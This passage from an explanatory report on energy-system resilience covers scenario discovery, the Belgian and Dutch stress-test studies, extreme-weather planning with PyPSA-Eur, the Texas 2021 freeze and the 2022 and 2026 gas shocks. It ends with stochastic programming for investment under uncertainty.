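2. List the uncertain conditions with a range for each, and have a computer generate hundreds or thousands of scenarios from them.
3. Run every plan through every scenario.
4. Find the conditions that the failures have in common.
5. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

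In a slide presentation, Lempert (2015) describes the models in step 3 as tools for working out the consequences of different sets of assumptions without favouring any one set. People who disagree about the chance of a trade war can still agree that a particular plan fails if one happens.

Step 4 is known as scenario discovery. The overview *scenario discovery* refers readers to a 2010 article by Bryant and Lempert, *Thinking inside the box*, and lists uses in water management and climate policy. The aim is a short rule that describes most of the failures. Two measures show how good a rule is:

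$$
\text{density}=\frac{\text{failures that fit the rule}}{\text{scenarios that fit the rule}},\qquad
\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{failures that fit the rule}}{\text{all failures}}
$$

Suppose a plan fails in 300 of 1,000 scenarios. The rule "imports stop and demand rises by more than a fifth" fits 200 scenarios, and the plan fails in 180 of them. The rule has a density of 90% (180 of 200) and a coverage of 60% (180 of 300). The rule is a reliable warning, but the other 120 failures have some other cause.

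Analysts mostly use one of two algorithms to find such rules. The patient rule induction method starts with all the scenarios and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the range of one condition, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining scenarios. A classification tree splits the scenarios in two with a yes-or-no question, such as whether imports exceed a certain level, then splits each group again, each time using the question that makes the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. The Gini index, the usual measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of failures. It is 0.5 for an even mix and zero if all the scenarios have the same outcome.

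In *Robust investment strategies for electricity distribution network expansion*, Marang (2025) applied the full process to a real plan. Stedin, a Dutch grid operator, planned to build a second substation in one area once demand there reached 40,000 kilowatts. Marang varied eleven conditions, including electric-car charging, rooftop solar power and construction delays, to produce 1,000 scenarios for 2025 to 2052. The existing substation ran short of capacity at some point in every scenario, most often around 2034 and 2037 and again around 2049 and 2052.

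The revised plan starts the new substation in 2025 regardless of demand, and connects new solar parks only to it. The share of scenarios without any shortage rose from zero to 23.4% at the existing substation and stayed at around 46.6% at the new one, so the plan still fails in most scenarios. The search also showed that the shortages at the existing substation in 2031 and 2034 came largely from late construction, and those at the new one around 2050 came from rooftop solar panels sending too much power into the grid. A second substation can't solve either problem, so Marang recommends tighter project management and batteries next to large solar roofs.

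### Belgium's 46 ways to go wrong

Coppitters and colleagues applied a similar method to Belgium's whole energy system, including heating, transport and industry, from 2020 to 2050. Belgium is densely populated and has limited room for renewables, so it expects to import much of its energy. The study's results differ noticeably between the 2025 preprint and the April 2026 journal article.

The journal article describes the possible events with 46 parameters. Forty of them set the severity of ten kinds of setback in 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050, each at one of six levels from no effect to the worst case. The other six set the dates when existing nuclear plants close and new technologies arrive. The preprint's supplement defines the worst cases.

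| Event | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Loss of imported electrofuels, biofuels or electricity (three parameters at each date) | Supply stops |
| Opposition to solar, onshore wind or offshore wind (three at each date) | No new building, though existing plants keep running |
| Resistance to new heating systems or new vehicles (two at each date) | No replacements, where normally up to a third of heating systems and half of vehicles could change in five years |
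| Weaker exchange rate with Asia | Imported equipment costs 40% more |
| Higher energy demand | 15% extra at each date, or 60% by 2050 |
| Closure of existing nuclear plants | Closed from 2035 |
| Failure of small reactors, geothermal power, ammonia-fired power plants, ammonia cracking or carbon capture | Never available, instead of from 2040 |

Electrofuels are fuels made with electricity, such as hydrogen, ammonia or synthetic methane. Ammonia cracking turns imported ammonia back into hydrogen.

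Forty parameters have six levels each, four have four levels, nuclear closure has five, and carbon capture is either available or not. The number of possible scenarios is therefore

$$
6^{40}\times 4^{4}\times 5\times 2 \approx 3\times 10^{34}
$$

which Coppitters and colleagues round up to about 10³⁵. They ran 1,000. To choose them, they used a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a space more evenly than random draws do. Each point consists of one number between 0 and 1 for every parameter, which a simple formula converts into a level. For a parameter with six levels, a value *s* becomes ⌊6*s*⌋/5, where the brackets mean rounding down, so 0.57 becomes 3/5, or 60% of the worst case.

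According to the preprint, one short-sighted run takes about six minutes on an ordinary four-core computer. A planner could therefore test a single plan against 1,000 scenarios in roughly four days, or faster with several computers. A small ministry could run these tests, although the model is fast partly because it treats Belgium as a single point without internal transmission limits.

### What no plan survives

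Coppitters and colleagues first solved every scenario with perfect foresight. If a planner who knows about every setback from the beginning still fails, no plan in the model could have succeeded. They call the conditions behind such failures dealbreakers.

A scenario counts as a failure if Belgium exceeds its carbon budget of 1.5 billion tonnes or if staying within it costs too much. The cost limit is set by ranking the scenarios that meet the budget from cheapest to most expensive and finding where costs start to climb steeply, defined as the point where covering another 1% of scenarios adds more than 5 percentage points to the cost. With 1,000 scenarios, this is the first scenario after the cheapest tenth that costs over half a percentage point more than the one before it.

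When carbon capture became available in 2040, 99.9% of the scenarios succeeded. Without it, the classification tree found four sets of conditions that lead to failure:

- Belgium can import no electrofuels in 2050.
- It can import less than 110 terawatt-hours in 2050, and energy demand is more than 14% above expectations.
- Some imports remain, but demand is more than 43% too high and the existing nuclear plants have closed by 2050.
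- Demand is 35% to 43% too high, the existing nuclear plants have closed, and either small reactors or geothermal power is still missing in 2050.

The second condition excludes few cases. Demand can rise by up to 15% at each of four dates, in steps of 3 percentage points, and all the steps are equally common, so about 95% of the possible combinations end more than 14% above expectations. In practice, Belgium fails without carbon capture if electrofuel imports fall below 110 terawatt-hours, or 40% of the 275 that the preprint expected for 2050.

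The preprint has a harsher main result, that losing all electrofuel imports in 2050 breaks the plan with or without carbon capture. This is probably because carbon capture in that version could only supply carbon dioxide for making fuels, so it could not offset emissions from elsewhere. The journal version removes this restriction, but it lets carbon capture expand at any speed from 2040, because the model does not limit build rates to how fast an industry can grow. Given two decades of cancelled carbon capture projects in Britain, a cautious planner would give more weight to the scenarios without carbon capture, where both versions agree about electrofuels.

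2050 stands out partly because the model ends there. A country that loses its imports in 2035 has three more rounds of investment in which to recover, as German energy use did after the price shock, but after a loss in 2050 there are none, and the model enforces the final emission limit strictly. In reality, Belgium would miss its target for some years while it built something else, which would be a serious failure but would not end the transition.

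### Starting from a decision in 2030

The second stage solves the survivable scenarios again in five-year steps, without foresight, starting from investments already fixed for 2030. The carbon budget becomes a series of interim limits, which the planner can exceed at a heavy penalty, but the planner has to make up the excess later.

The short-sighted baseline simply chooses the cheapest investments for 2030. Coppitters and colleagues compared it with four other starting points, which they based on Belgian policy documents and on past delays:

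- **Early renewables** means building wind and solar power to their full potential by 2030, with 104 gigawatts of solar and 8 of offshore wind. The baseline has 28 and 4.7. Both have 20 gigawatts of onshore wind.
- **Delayed renewables** means adding no wind or solar capacity between 2025 and 2030.
- **Early hydrogen** means investing at once in electrolysers, fuel-cell trucks and buses, and hydrogen-fired heating.
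- **Early nuclear closure** means giving up nuclear power by 2030.

| Decision for 2030 | Survivable scenarios managed, preprint | Survivable scenarios managed, journal version | Total cost if nothing goes wrong, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early renewables | 93% | 85% | €954 billion |
| Short-sighted baseline | 71% | 73% | €926 billion |
| Delayed renewables | 65% | 72% | €940 billion |
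| Early hydrogen | 49% | 71% | €993 billion |
| Early nuclear closure | 42% | 59% | €971 billion |

Early renewables came first and early nuclear closure last in both versions. The middle three are now so close that their order means little, especially since the preprint's supplement reports that such shares settle only to within about 5% after 1,000 scenarios. The journal article still concludes that delaying renewables makes Belgium more vulnerable. Its figures support this for cost, since delay adds €14 billion even when nothing goes wrong and makes surprises more expensive to handle, but hardly for the share of scenarios managed, which is 72% instead of 73%.

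Several changes to the method could explain the shifts. Besides freeing carbon capture, the journal version replaces a carbon limit that tightens every year with a carbon budget, and it defines excessive cost more loosely. The cut-off is now where another 1% of scenarios adds 5 percentage points to the cost, up from 1 in the preprint. A looser cost limit helps expensive plans such as early hydrogen more, which fits that plan's jump from 49% to 71%.

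Building renewables early costs €28 billion more than the baseline, or 3%, if no surprise occurs. In the preprint, the extra cost was €59 billion (€992 billion against €933 billion), or about 6%, mainly because Belgium bought equipment that would have been cheaper a few years later. If failure would cost €280 billion, for example, the extra €28 billion pays for itself on average once there is a 10% chance of a surprise that only the early-renewables plan would survive. Early renewables can also save money in difficult scenarios that both plans survive, which would lower the required chance.

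To find out why the short-sighted plans failed, the preprint trained another tree on each plan's results and calculated how much each condition contributed to the tree's predictions, with the contributions adding up to 1. For the baseline, opposition to solar power scored 0.64, the loss of electrofuels in 2045 scored 0.19, and higher demand scored 0.17. The baseline leaves much of its solar power for later, when the public may no longer accept it. With early renewables, the panels are already in place, so opposition is no longer among the main causes of failure. The main causes are then higher demand, at 0.46, and the loss of electrofuels in 2045 and 2050. In the journal version, the availability of carbon capture is also among the main causes.

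This advantage depends on the timing of the events. None can happen before 2035, so nobody opposes the 104 gigawatts of solar power Belgium has to build by 2030, and the exchange rate can't make the panels more expensive. A government that tried to build nearly four times the baseline's solar power in the same few years would probably meet the opposition it was trying to avoid. The result supports building renewables earlier than in the cheapest plan, but it can't show that Belgium could build this much by 2030.

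Early nuclear closure, by contrast, makes one of the 46 possible setbacks certain, and in the preprint it also permanently bans small reactors. Testing it therefore measures the effect of a lasting ban as well as that of an early decision, as does the British test of waiting for a unicorn technology.

### Reading the percentages

The 85% is a share of the sampled scenarios that a planner with perfect foresight could survive, not a chance of success. Coppitters and colleagues sampled the possibilities evenly, regardless of how likely they are. For example, a complete loss of electrofuels in 2050 occurs in about a sixth of the scenarios because it is one of six possible levels. An average scenario has about 33 of the 40 six-level parameters set above zero, and its 2050 energy demand is 30% higher than expected. Hardly any real thirty-year period would bring so many setbacks, so the actual chance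 of success could be much higher than 85%. It could also be lower if the few events that matter most are likely.

The parameters also vary independently, although real events often happen together. A war at sea could cut off supplies of electrofuels, biofuels and solar panels at once, and an economic crisis that weakened the currency would probably also reduce energy demand. Coppitters and colleagues left out such links because invented correlations would give a false impression of precision. That is reasonable in a search for weak points, but a planner comparing the average performance of two plans should check whether their ranking holds when related events happen together.

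The dealbreakers apply only to Belgium. A country with more land, hydropower or wind might manage without electrofuels but fail for another reason, such as a lack of transmission lines, which the Belgian model leaves out. The model also assumes a single rational planner, so real governments and companies would probably do worse. Modellers can use the method anywhere if they choose new events and redefine failure.

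All 46 parameters describe bad news, so the test never includes a future in which extra equipment turns out to be unnecessary, as happened in Italy. Baiocco, Colombo and Rocco (2025), in *Defining Resilient Energy Pathways*, modelled the Italian power system from 2000 and gave the planner the official demand forecasts of the time, with a revision every five years. The forecasts for the early 2000s were much too high. By the time this became clear, investors had already committed to many new gas plants, and Italy was left with a lasting surplus. With perfect foresight, the model built less capacity than Italy did. It came closer to the actual capacity when given the wrong forecasts. The surplus raised total cost only slightly, but owners of underused plants had to wait longer to recover their money.

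The same risk affects the remedy for Belgium's main dealbreaker. Coppitters and colleagues suggest using several suppliers and routes, which may cost more, and securing electrofuels through long-term contracts like those that helped start the trade in liquefied natural gas. These contracts would include take-or-pay clauses, under which the buyer pays for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't need it. Belgium would therefore have to keep paying if demand fell short, as it did in Italy, or if a cheaper fuel appeared. A test with only shortages can miss this risk. Adding scenarios with low demand and cheap alternatives would show how large a contract is worth signing.

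## Preparing for extreme weather and fuel shortages

The setbacks in the Belgian test last for years, so its planner has time to build something else. But in a bitterly cold week without wind, or when a blocked shipping lane cuts off fuel, the system can use only the plants, lines and fuel already in place. These depend on the weather and fuel data in the planning model, because a cost-minimising model adds no protection against events missing from that data.

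### Why average weather misleads

Suppose winter demand is 100 gigawatts and wind normally supplies 50. One winter has a calm week in December, when wind supplies only 15, and the next has its calm week in January. In both, other plants must supply 85 gigawatts during the calm week. A planner who averages the two winters week by week gets two weeks in which wind supplies 32.5 gigawatts, and builds 67.5 gigawatts of other plants. The system is then 17.5 gigawatts short during the calm week of each real winter.

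Using a single real year avoids this error, but the plan then depends heavily on which year is chosen. In *Using power system modelling outputs to identify weather-induced extreme events*, Grochowicz, van Greevenbroek and Bloomfield (2024) used the open-source model PyPSA-Eur, with 90 network points and hourly data, to plan a carbon-free European power system separately for each of 40 weather years. Yearly electricity costs ranged from €216 billion to €330 billion. The most expensive day made up 12.4% of the year's cost on average, and the most expensive week between 18% and 77%.

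*Preparing for the worst* (Grochowicz, Bloomfield and Victoria, 2025) extended the analysis to 80 years of weather, from 1941 to 2021. The model built almost no backup plants for the weather of 2019–20, but 77 gigawatts for that of 1965–66. A planner who planned for the weather of 2019–20 would be badly prepared for a winter like 1965–66.

### Choosing the weather years

There are four common ways to use many weather years, according to Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*.

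| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A separate plan for each year | No plan has to work in more than one year |
| One plan for a long run of consecutive years | The model knows the weather decades ahead, and in one example drew down its stores over nearly ten years |
| One plan that has to work in every year | The operator still knows each year's weather in advance |
| One plan, operated month by month without knowing what comes next | The calculation is so heavy that the rest of the model has to be simple |

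Grochowicz and colleagues suggest planning with a handful of the 80 weather years, including some that are hard throughout and some with a short extreme. The first group includes years with high total cost, little wind and high winter demand, such as 1941–42, 1962–63 and 1984–85. Planners can find short extremes by looking for the highest net load (demand minus wind and solar output). The best example is 1965–66. None of the 80 years combined a harsh winter with an equally severe week, but a planner can construct such a year by putting the worst days of January 1966 into the winter of 1962–63. Each weather year should run from July to June so that no winter is cut in half.

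Official practice can be less demanding. The latest adequacy assessment by Europe's grid operators uses three weather scenarios. The operators chose them to reproduce the revenues of thermal plants, not for how severely they would strain the power system.

Many of the hardest years were in the 1960s, when winds were weaker and winters colder. A planner can adjust an old year to today's climate by adding the warming since then to its temperatures and recalculating the demand for heating and cooling. The warmer temperatures reduce heating demand in January 1966, but electric heating has the opposite effect because it makes demand more sensitive to cold. Wind needs separate treatment because it varies from decade to decade and could weaken again. It seems safest to test the hard years both as recorded and as adjusted, and to add events from climate models that have not yet been recorded.

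In hot regions, summer may be the dangerous season. Patel (2026) reports in *From Tail Risk to Design Baseline* that grid planners now treat extreme heat as a normal operating condition.

### The weeks that determine what to build

Both PyPSA-Eur studies use the shadow price of electricity to identify "system-defining events", short periods that account for much of the investment in a plan. The shadow price here is how much the total cost would fall if demand in one place were one megawatt-hour lower in a given hour. It rises sharply in hours for which the model has to build extra equipment, because lower demand would then save construction costs too.

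The method has four steps:

1. Find the cheapest system for one weather year.
2. Multiply demand by the shadow price at every network point in every hour.
3. Add up the results and look for periods of up to two weeks in which they reach €100 billion.
4. Where such periods overlap, keep only one.

In symbols, an event that starts in hour *t*₀ and lasts *T* hours qualifies if

$$
\sum_n\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+T-1} d_{n,t}\,\lambda_{n,t}\ \ge\ C,\qquad T\le 336
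$$

where *d* is demand at point *n*, *λ* is the shadow price and *C* is €100 billion. This threshold is between 30% and 46% of a whole year's electricity cost in the earlier study.

That study found 32 events in 40 years, all between November and February. They lasted 2 to 13 days, with an average of 7. The average partly reflects the method, because Grochowicz and colleagues chose the threshold so that events would last about as long as the model's hydrogen stores take to empty.

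To check the method, they also operated each of the 40 systems in every weather year and recorded unmet demand. All but one of the 32 events overlapped with the worst week of its year. Net load alone often identified different weeks, because it leaves out storage and transmission. In December 2007, for example, a calm, cold week followed another week of high prices, and some hydrogen stores had not had time to fill.

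In the later study, Grochowicz and colleagues modelled storage in more detail and found 41 events in 80 years, or about one every two years. They divided the events into four types.

| Type | What happens | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe power deficit | Very high demand coincides with very little wind, as in January 1966 | Much more backup capacity |
| Power deficit | A milder version of the same thing | Existing plants, batteries and some backup |
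| Cascading event | Two power deficits follow each other closely, over up to ten days | Backup, and enough stored energy for both |
| Energy deficit | A longer shortage with a lower peak | More stored hydrogen or other fuel |

Energy deficits are easier to plan for than power deficits because extra hydrogen storage is fairly cheap. In a power deficit, the stores may hold plenty of hydrogen, but the system has too few fuel cells or turbines to turn it into electricity quickly enough.

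During the events, wind's share of generation fell from about half to between 15% and 30%, and net load reached as much as 540 gigawatts. Existing nuclear, biomass and hydropower plants could supply about 300 gigawatts. Batteries could add up to 190 gigawatts in the peak hours but could not last through the event. Backup plants had to supply the rest.

More transmission lowered total cost but barely reduced the severity of the events. The calm weather often covered the North Sea, where many of the wind farms are, so there was little spare wind power to send elsewhere. Better connections also made it profitable to build more onshore wind, which increased the system's dependence on wind.

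### Why backup plants struggle to earn their cost

The backup plants ran at full output for fewer than 50 to 100 hours a year. They still recovered their costs in the model because it planned each system for a single year, with that year's weather known in advance. A real plant would also have to cover its costs through mild years, when it would run less.

A hypothetical plant that runs only during extreme events, for 80 hours each time, needs €60,000 per megawatt each year to cover its construction cost. It must earn €1,500 per megawatt-hour above its fuel cost if an event occurs every two years, and €15,000 if one occurs every twenty years. A government may not allow such prices, and a bank may not lend against them. An investor who looks ten years ahead also has about a 60% chance of seeing no once-in-twenty-years event.

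Keeping old gas plants is a cheaper technical solution than building new backup. When Grochowicz and colleagues required a 99% cut in emissions instead of 100%, Europe's existing 195 gigawatts of gas plants replaced all the new backup. But these plants didn't recover their capital costs in any of the 80 weather years, so their owners would have good reason to close them. In their assessment, European grid operators likewise expect low use to make many gas plants unprofitable by 2030, even though Europe would later need 50 gigawatts of new ones.

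One way to prepare is a capacity market, which pays plants for being available as well as for the electricity they sell. In *A proof of concept for simulating long-term energy system development*, Sagdur (2021) modelled short-sighted investors in an isolated system based on the Netherlands. A capacity market improved security of supply and lowered total consumer costs in both futures tested. Seasonal storage alone did not always prevent shortages. Sagdur acknowledges that two futures are too few to show that capacity markets always help, but the result is evidence against relying on rare price spikes to pay for backup.

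### Operating storage without knowing the weather

The PyPSA-Eur studies assume that the operator knows the whole year's weather in advance, so it can fill the hydrogen stores just in time for a calm week in January, or let them run low if the winter will be windy. Actual weather forecasts are reliable for only about ten days, so a real operator needs to keep a reserve for bad weather, even though it may not be used.

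Schmidt measured the effect of this difference for Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in 2050, using weather from 1982 to 2017. Each country had a fully decarbonised energy system with hydrogen storage in salt caverns. In the benchmark, the planner had to choose one set of equipment for all 35 weather years, but the operator knew each year's weather from the start. In the other version, the operator knew only the current month. The operator's problem in month *t* is then

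$$
Q_t(e_{t-1},\xi_t)=\min_{e_t}\ \bigl\{\text{cost}_t+\mathbb{E}[\,Q_{t+1}(e_t,\xi_{t+1})\,]\bigr\}
$$

Here *e* is the stored energy at the end of the month, *ξ* is the month's weather, and *Q* is the lowest expected cost from that month onwards. Using more hydrogen now reduces this month's cost but leaves less for later months, raising their expected cost. The solution method simulates many years forwards, then works backwards through the months to improve its estimate of the stored hydrogen's value.

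The value of stored hydrogen reflects both the chance of running out and the cost of doing so. In August, with stores 80% full, hydrogen in the German system was worth €127 per megawatt-hour. Given conversion losses, making hydrogen was worthwhile when electricity cost less than €89 per megawatt-hour, and turning it back into electricity was worthwhile when the price was above €318.

Operators without a year-long forecast stockpiled. British stores were nearly full by October and stayed that way until the turn of the year. Stocks never fell more than 3.9 terawatt-hours below their starting level, compared with 20 when the operator knew the weather. This changed what was worth building:

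| Change when the operator sees only the current month | Germany | Spain | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity | +48 GW (13%) | +15 GW (7%) | +30 GW (25%) |
| Onshore wind capacity | Small change | Small change | −7.9 GW (20%) |
| Battery energy capacity | +9% | +3% | +86% |
| Hydrogen cavern capacity | −8% | Increase | −11% |

Solar power gained because it produces reliably in summer and early autumn, when operators have to fill the stores. An ordinary operator can't count on a windy spell in December to fill them later, as a farsighted one can. The effect was largest in the United Kingdom, which depends most on wind. Operators mainly changed how full they kept the stores, so cavern capacity hardly grew.

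These shifts were small compared with the differences between plans for single weather years. Choosing the right years therefore probably matters more than modelling what the operator does not know, although a plan that depends on hydrogen storage needs both. Most of the stockpiling disappeared when the country could import unlimited hydrogen at €250 per megawatt-hour.

Schmidt's model assumes a month of perfect forecasting, which is too generous, so the true effect may be larger. But it also leaves out trade with neighbours, which exaggerates the need for storage. The model draws each month's weather independently, and it creates an end effect by heavily penalising stores that end June below their starting level.

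### Texas, February 2021: when backup fails too

In Texas in February 2021, many backup plants did not start when the system needed them, although the discussion so far has assumed that they always do. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry by the US energy regulator and the body responsible for grid reliability standards, found that 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states failed, lost output or could not start. Gas plants made up 58% of these units and wind farms 27%.

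Freezing caused 44.2% of these failures, and fuel problems, mostly gas shortages, caused another 31.4%. Wells and processing plants froze, and gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average. When the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, cut power to customers to save the grid, some of the cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the fuel shortage worse.

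For more than two days, an average of 34 gigawatts of capacity was unavailable in Texas, equal to nearly half the state's record winter demand. ERCOT cut off up to 20 gigawatts of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died, most from causes connected with the power cuts.

This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disabled many components at once. Suppose a system has 100 equal plants, each with a 10% chance of being out of service. If they fail independently, the chance that half are out at the same time is less than one in 10²³. A severe freeze affects all the plants, their fuel and demand together, so that calculation doesn't apply.

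A reserve margin can hide the problem because a freeze reduces the share of capacity that operators can count on from most gas plants at once. Building more of the same plants, with the same exposed pipes and gas wells, would have added less protection than the margin indicated. Planners can test this better with a single cold scenario in which demand rises while output from plants, gas wells and wind farms falls.

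Planners also shouldn't rely on the minimum operating temperatures that owners state for their plants. FERC and NERC found that 81% of the freeze-related failures in 2021 happened at temperatures above the plant's stated limit. A similar freeze in 2011 had already led to recommendations on winter protection, yet unplanned outages in 2021 were more than four times as large. FERC and NERC called for mandatory protection of critical parts, retrofits of existing plants and corrective plans after any failure from freezing.

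Interconnection made a clear difference. ERCOT could import little more than 1 gigawatt. The neighbouring operator MISO imported nearly 13 gigawatts from the east, where the weather was milder, and passed some of it on to another neighbour, SPP. On average, SPP had 20 gigawatts of generation unavailable and the southern part of MISO had 14.5 gigawatts, about as much in total as Texas. Yet at their worst they cut off only 3.4 gigawatts of demand between them. Their demand and spare capacity also differed from those in Texas, so imports may not explain the whole gap.

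### Europe's gas crisis of 2022

The fuel shortage in Texas lasted days, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas scarce and expensive in Europe for many months. *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* used the European crisis to test the PyPSA-Eur model. It ran the model on real data for 35 countries from 2020 to 2024 and compared the calculated electricity prices with market prices. The error below is the average gap between the two prices, as a percentage of their mean.

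| Version of the model | Average error, 2020–2024 | Error in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fuel and carbon prices, whole year known in advance | 53.5% | 96.7% |
| Actual fuel and carbon prices, whole year known in advance | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| Actual fuel and carbon prices, two weeks known in advance | 20.8% | Not reported separately |

Using actual fuel prices improved the results far more than shortening the operator's foresight did. A planner who tests a gas shock with one average price for the year will therefore miss much of what happens.

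Even the best version of the model underestimated the price peaks of summer 2022. In most countries, it also estimated that companies would burn less gas and more coal than they did. It left out start-up costs, long-term fuel contracts and unexpected plant failures, all of which could help explain the difference.

Some errors made the crisis look worse than it was. For Spain, the model produced a price spike of about €600 per megawatt-hour in August 2022. This spike never happened because the government had capped the gas price used in the electricity market. For Norway, the model forced reservoirs to return to the same level every two weeks, so they could not save water for the winter, which created an artificial shortage of up to 25% of demand. A failed resilience test can result from a mistake in the model, and a planner should rule that out before paying for new plants.

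The test also represents the gas crisis only through prices. In the model, a power station that can pay the market price can always get gas, which was not true in Texas.

### The fuel shock of 2026

The war on Iran that began at the end of February 2026 caused a comparable shock, although its effects differ greatly between countries. It effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for almost 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026). Between March and June, deliveries from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates fell by 35 billion cubic metres compared with a year earlier. Other producers made up about three quarters of the loss. In March, gas prices in Europe and Asia reached their highest monthly averages since January 2023.

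An interim peace agreement in June brought only temporary relief. By September, the Asian price was close to $30 per million British thermal units, compared with about $10 before the war, according to The Express Tribune's *Energy disruption hits Bangladesh and Pakistan as Gulf crisis worsens* (2026).

Bangladesh suffered a shortage of LNG. It gets more than 40% of its electricity from imported LNG, and 95% of those imports once came from Qatar. The shortage caused blackouts and factory shutdowns, and 78% of knitwear factories in an industry survey had partly halted production. Pakistan also depended on Qatar for LNG, and turned to diplomacy with Iran to get cargoes through the Strait of Hormuz (Russell, 2026, *Pakistan’s LNG Imports Under Pressure*).

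Europe's power systems have coped better so far. European gas use fell slightly in the first half of 2026, largely because renewables produced more electricity. But EU gas stores were only 54% full on 19 July, compared with 82.3% at the same point in 2024, according to S&P Global. A group of experts overseen by the European Commission saw no immediate threat to winter supplies, though low stocks leave less gas in reserve if the winter is cold.

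The shock will also outlast the closure. Damage to Qatari plants and delays to new ones could remove about 120 billion cubic metres of LNG supply between 2026 and 2030, according to the IEA's *Middle East crisis disrupts international natural gas markets*. Planners who model a fuel cut-off as lasting only a month would miss most of that loss.

### What each option protects against

No single measure covers all these shocks.

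| Option | Calm, cold week | Freeze that disables plants and gas supply | Months without imported fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winterised plants and gas wells | Keep existing plants running | Yes | No |
| Fuel stocks | Yes, if there are enough plants to burn them | Yes, if the fuel is at the power station | Yes, until they run out |
| Reserve plants | Yes | Only if winterised and supplied with fuel | Only if they can use another fuel |
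| Batteries | Peak hours only | Peak hours only | No |
| Long-duration storage | Yes, if full | Yes, if full and winterised | Partly |
| Interconnection | Little, if the calm covers the continent | Yes, if neighbours have milder weather | Yes, if neighbours use other fuels |
| Demand reduction | Yes, if it can last for days | Reduces the shortage | Yes, at a cost to users |

Protection against one shock can increase exposure to another. Wind farms reduce the need for imported gas all year but make a week with little wind more dangerous. Gas-fired backup can supply power during such a week, but a war can cut off its fuel. A reserve plant with its own fuel stock protects against both risks, and a country that already has old gas plants may need to pay only for upkeep, winter protection and storage tanks.

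Countries can also share fuel stocks. The IEA's *Governments have opportunities to strengthen natural gas security* lists joint strategic reserves, stocks held in neighbouring countries and pooled rights to buy LNG in an emergency. The right choice depends on a country's geography, storage sites and reliance on imports. Shared reserves work best if members don't all need them at once. In the winter of 2025–26, severe cold in the United States, Europe and China pushed gas demand close to record levels, according to the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q2-2026* (2026).

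### Signs that a resilience test is too easy

- The weather years are recent, average or few, and nobody can say why the planner chose them. A European test should include at least one winter like 1962–63 and one event like January 1966.
- The model uses separate sample days. A calm week can't drain the stores if every day starts afresh.
- Plants fail independently, or the only failure tested is the loss of the largest one.
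- Gas is always available at some price, and that price stays the same all year.
- Storage starts the winter full without any explanation of how it got there, or the operator knows in October what the weather will be in January.
- Neighbouring countries always have electricity to spare, even when the same weather covers them.
- Results show only the total unmet demand over the year. A small total can hide a few hours with a very large shortage.
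- The plan relies on backup that runs for a few dozen hours a year but doesn't say who will pay to keep it.
- Cold weather and fuel shortages appear only in separate tests.
- The plan passes everything. The planner should then make the calm spell longer, the cold deeper or the fuel stocks smaller until the plan fails, and publish the point at which it does.

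## Choosing investments when scenarios can be given probabilities

Stress tests show which shocks would break a plan, but they don't show how much a planner should spend on protection. If the planner can put a rough probability on each scenario, stochastic programming can help decide this. It chooses today's investments to minimise the probability-weighted average cost across all scenarios, taking into account that the planner can react once events unfold.

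### Three options and one possible shock

Suppose a region needs new power stations and its planner sees a 20% chance of a lasting fuel shock. The planner can build either gas plants or clean plants now. It can also rely on gas for the time being, secure sites and grid connections for clean plants, and build them only if the shock comes. The table gives made-up total system costs in billions.

| Option | No shock | Shock | Average with a 20% chance of shock |
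|---|---|---|---|
| Gas now | 100 | 220 | 124 |
| Early clean build | 130 | 140 | 132 |
| Secure sites and grid now, build later | 108 | 175 | 121.4 |

The third option has the lowest average cost, even though it isn't the cheapest in either scenario. A planner who looked for the best plan in each scenario separately would choose gas for one and early clean plants for the other, and would never consider the sites.

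The planner doesn't need an exact probability. If *p* is the chance of a shock, securing sites costs 108 + 67*p* on average, gas costs 100 + 120*p*, and early clean plants cost 130 + 10*p*. Securing sites is cheapest for any probability between about 15% and 39%, so two experts who put the chance at 18% and 35% can recommend the same investment.

### Decisions before and after the shock

The simplest stochastic program has two stages. The planner makes some decisions now, then learns which scenario has occurred, then makes the rest. The later decisions are known as recourse. In symbols:

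$$
\min_{x}\ c\,x+\sum_{s}p_s\,Q_s(x),\qquad
Q_s(x)=\min_{y\ge 0}\ \{\,q_s\,y \;:\; T_s x+W_s y=h_s\,\}
$$

Here *x* stands for the decisions made now and *c* for their cost. Scenario *s* has probability *p*ₛ, and *y* stands for the decisions made after it occurs, at cost *q*ₛ. The last equation collects the constraints in that scenario, such as meeting demand with the capacity available. *Q*ₛ is the lowest cost of meeting these constraints, given what already exists.

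In the example, securing the sites costs 8 now. Finishing the job then costs 100 without a shock and 167 with one. With a 20% chance of a shock, the average total cost is 8 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 167 = 121.4.

The formula has one *x* for all scenarios but a separate *y* for each. The single *x* enforces the non-anticipativity rule, which says that today's decision cannot depend on information the planner does not have yet. Without the rule, the model would build gas in the scenario without a shock and clean plants in the other, which would not help a planner who has to choose before knowing which scenario will occur.

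Planning for a single average scenario also satisfies the rule, but it can lead to the wrong decision. NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, gives the example of a gas company that can buy fuel now for next winter, which is equally likely to be normal, cold or very cold. A unit costs $5 now plus $1 for storage, while next winter's average price is $6.17. If the company plans for the average winter, it stores all 143 units of average demand, and its average total cost over both winters is $1,479. If it uses the stochastic program, it stores only 100 units, the demand in a normal winter, and its average total cost is $1,400. The other 43 units are not worth storing because they would be wasted in a normal winter.

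The $79 saving is the value of the stochastic solution. Using an average scenario makes even less sense for a yes-or-no event such as an embargo, because the average would include a fifth of an embargo, which no region ever experiences.

### What a forecast or an option is worth

If the planner in the three-option example knew in advance whether the shock was coming, it would build gas in 80% of cases and clean plants in the other 20%. The average cost would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 140 = 108. Perfect information is therefore worth 121.4 − 108 = 13.4, and no forecast or study can be worth more for this decision.

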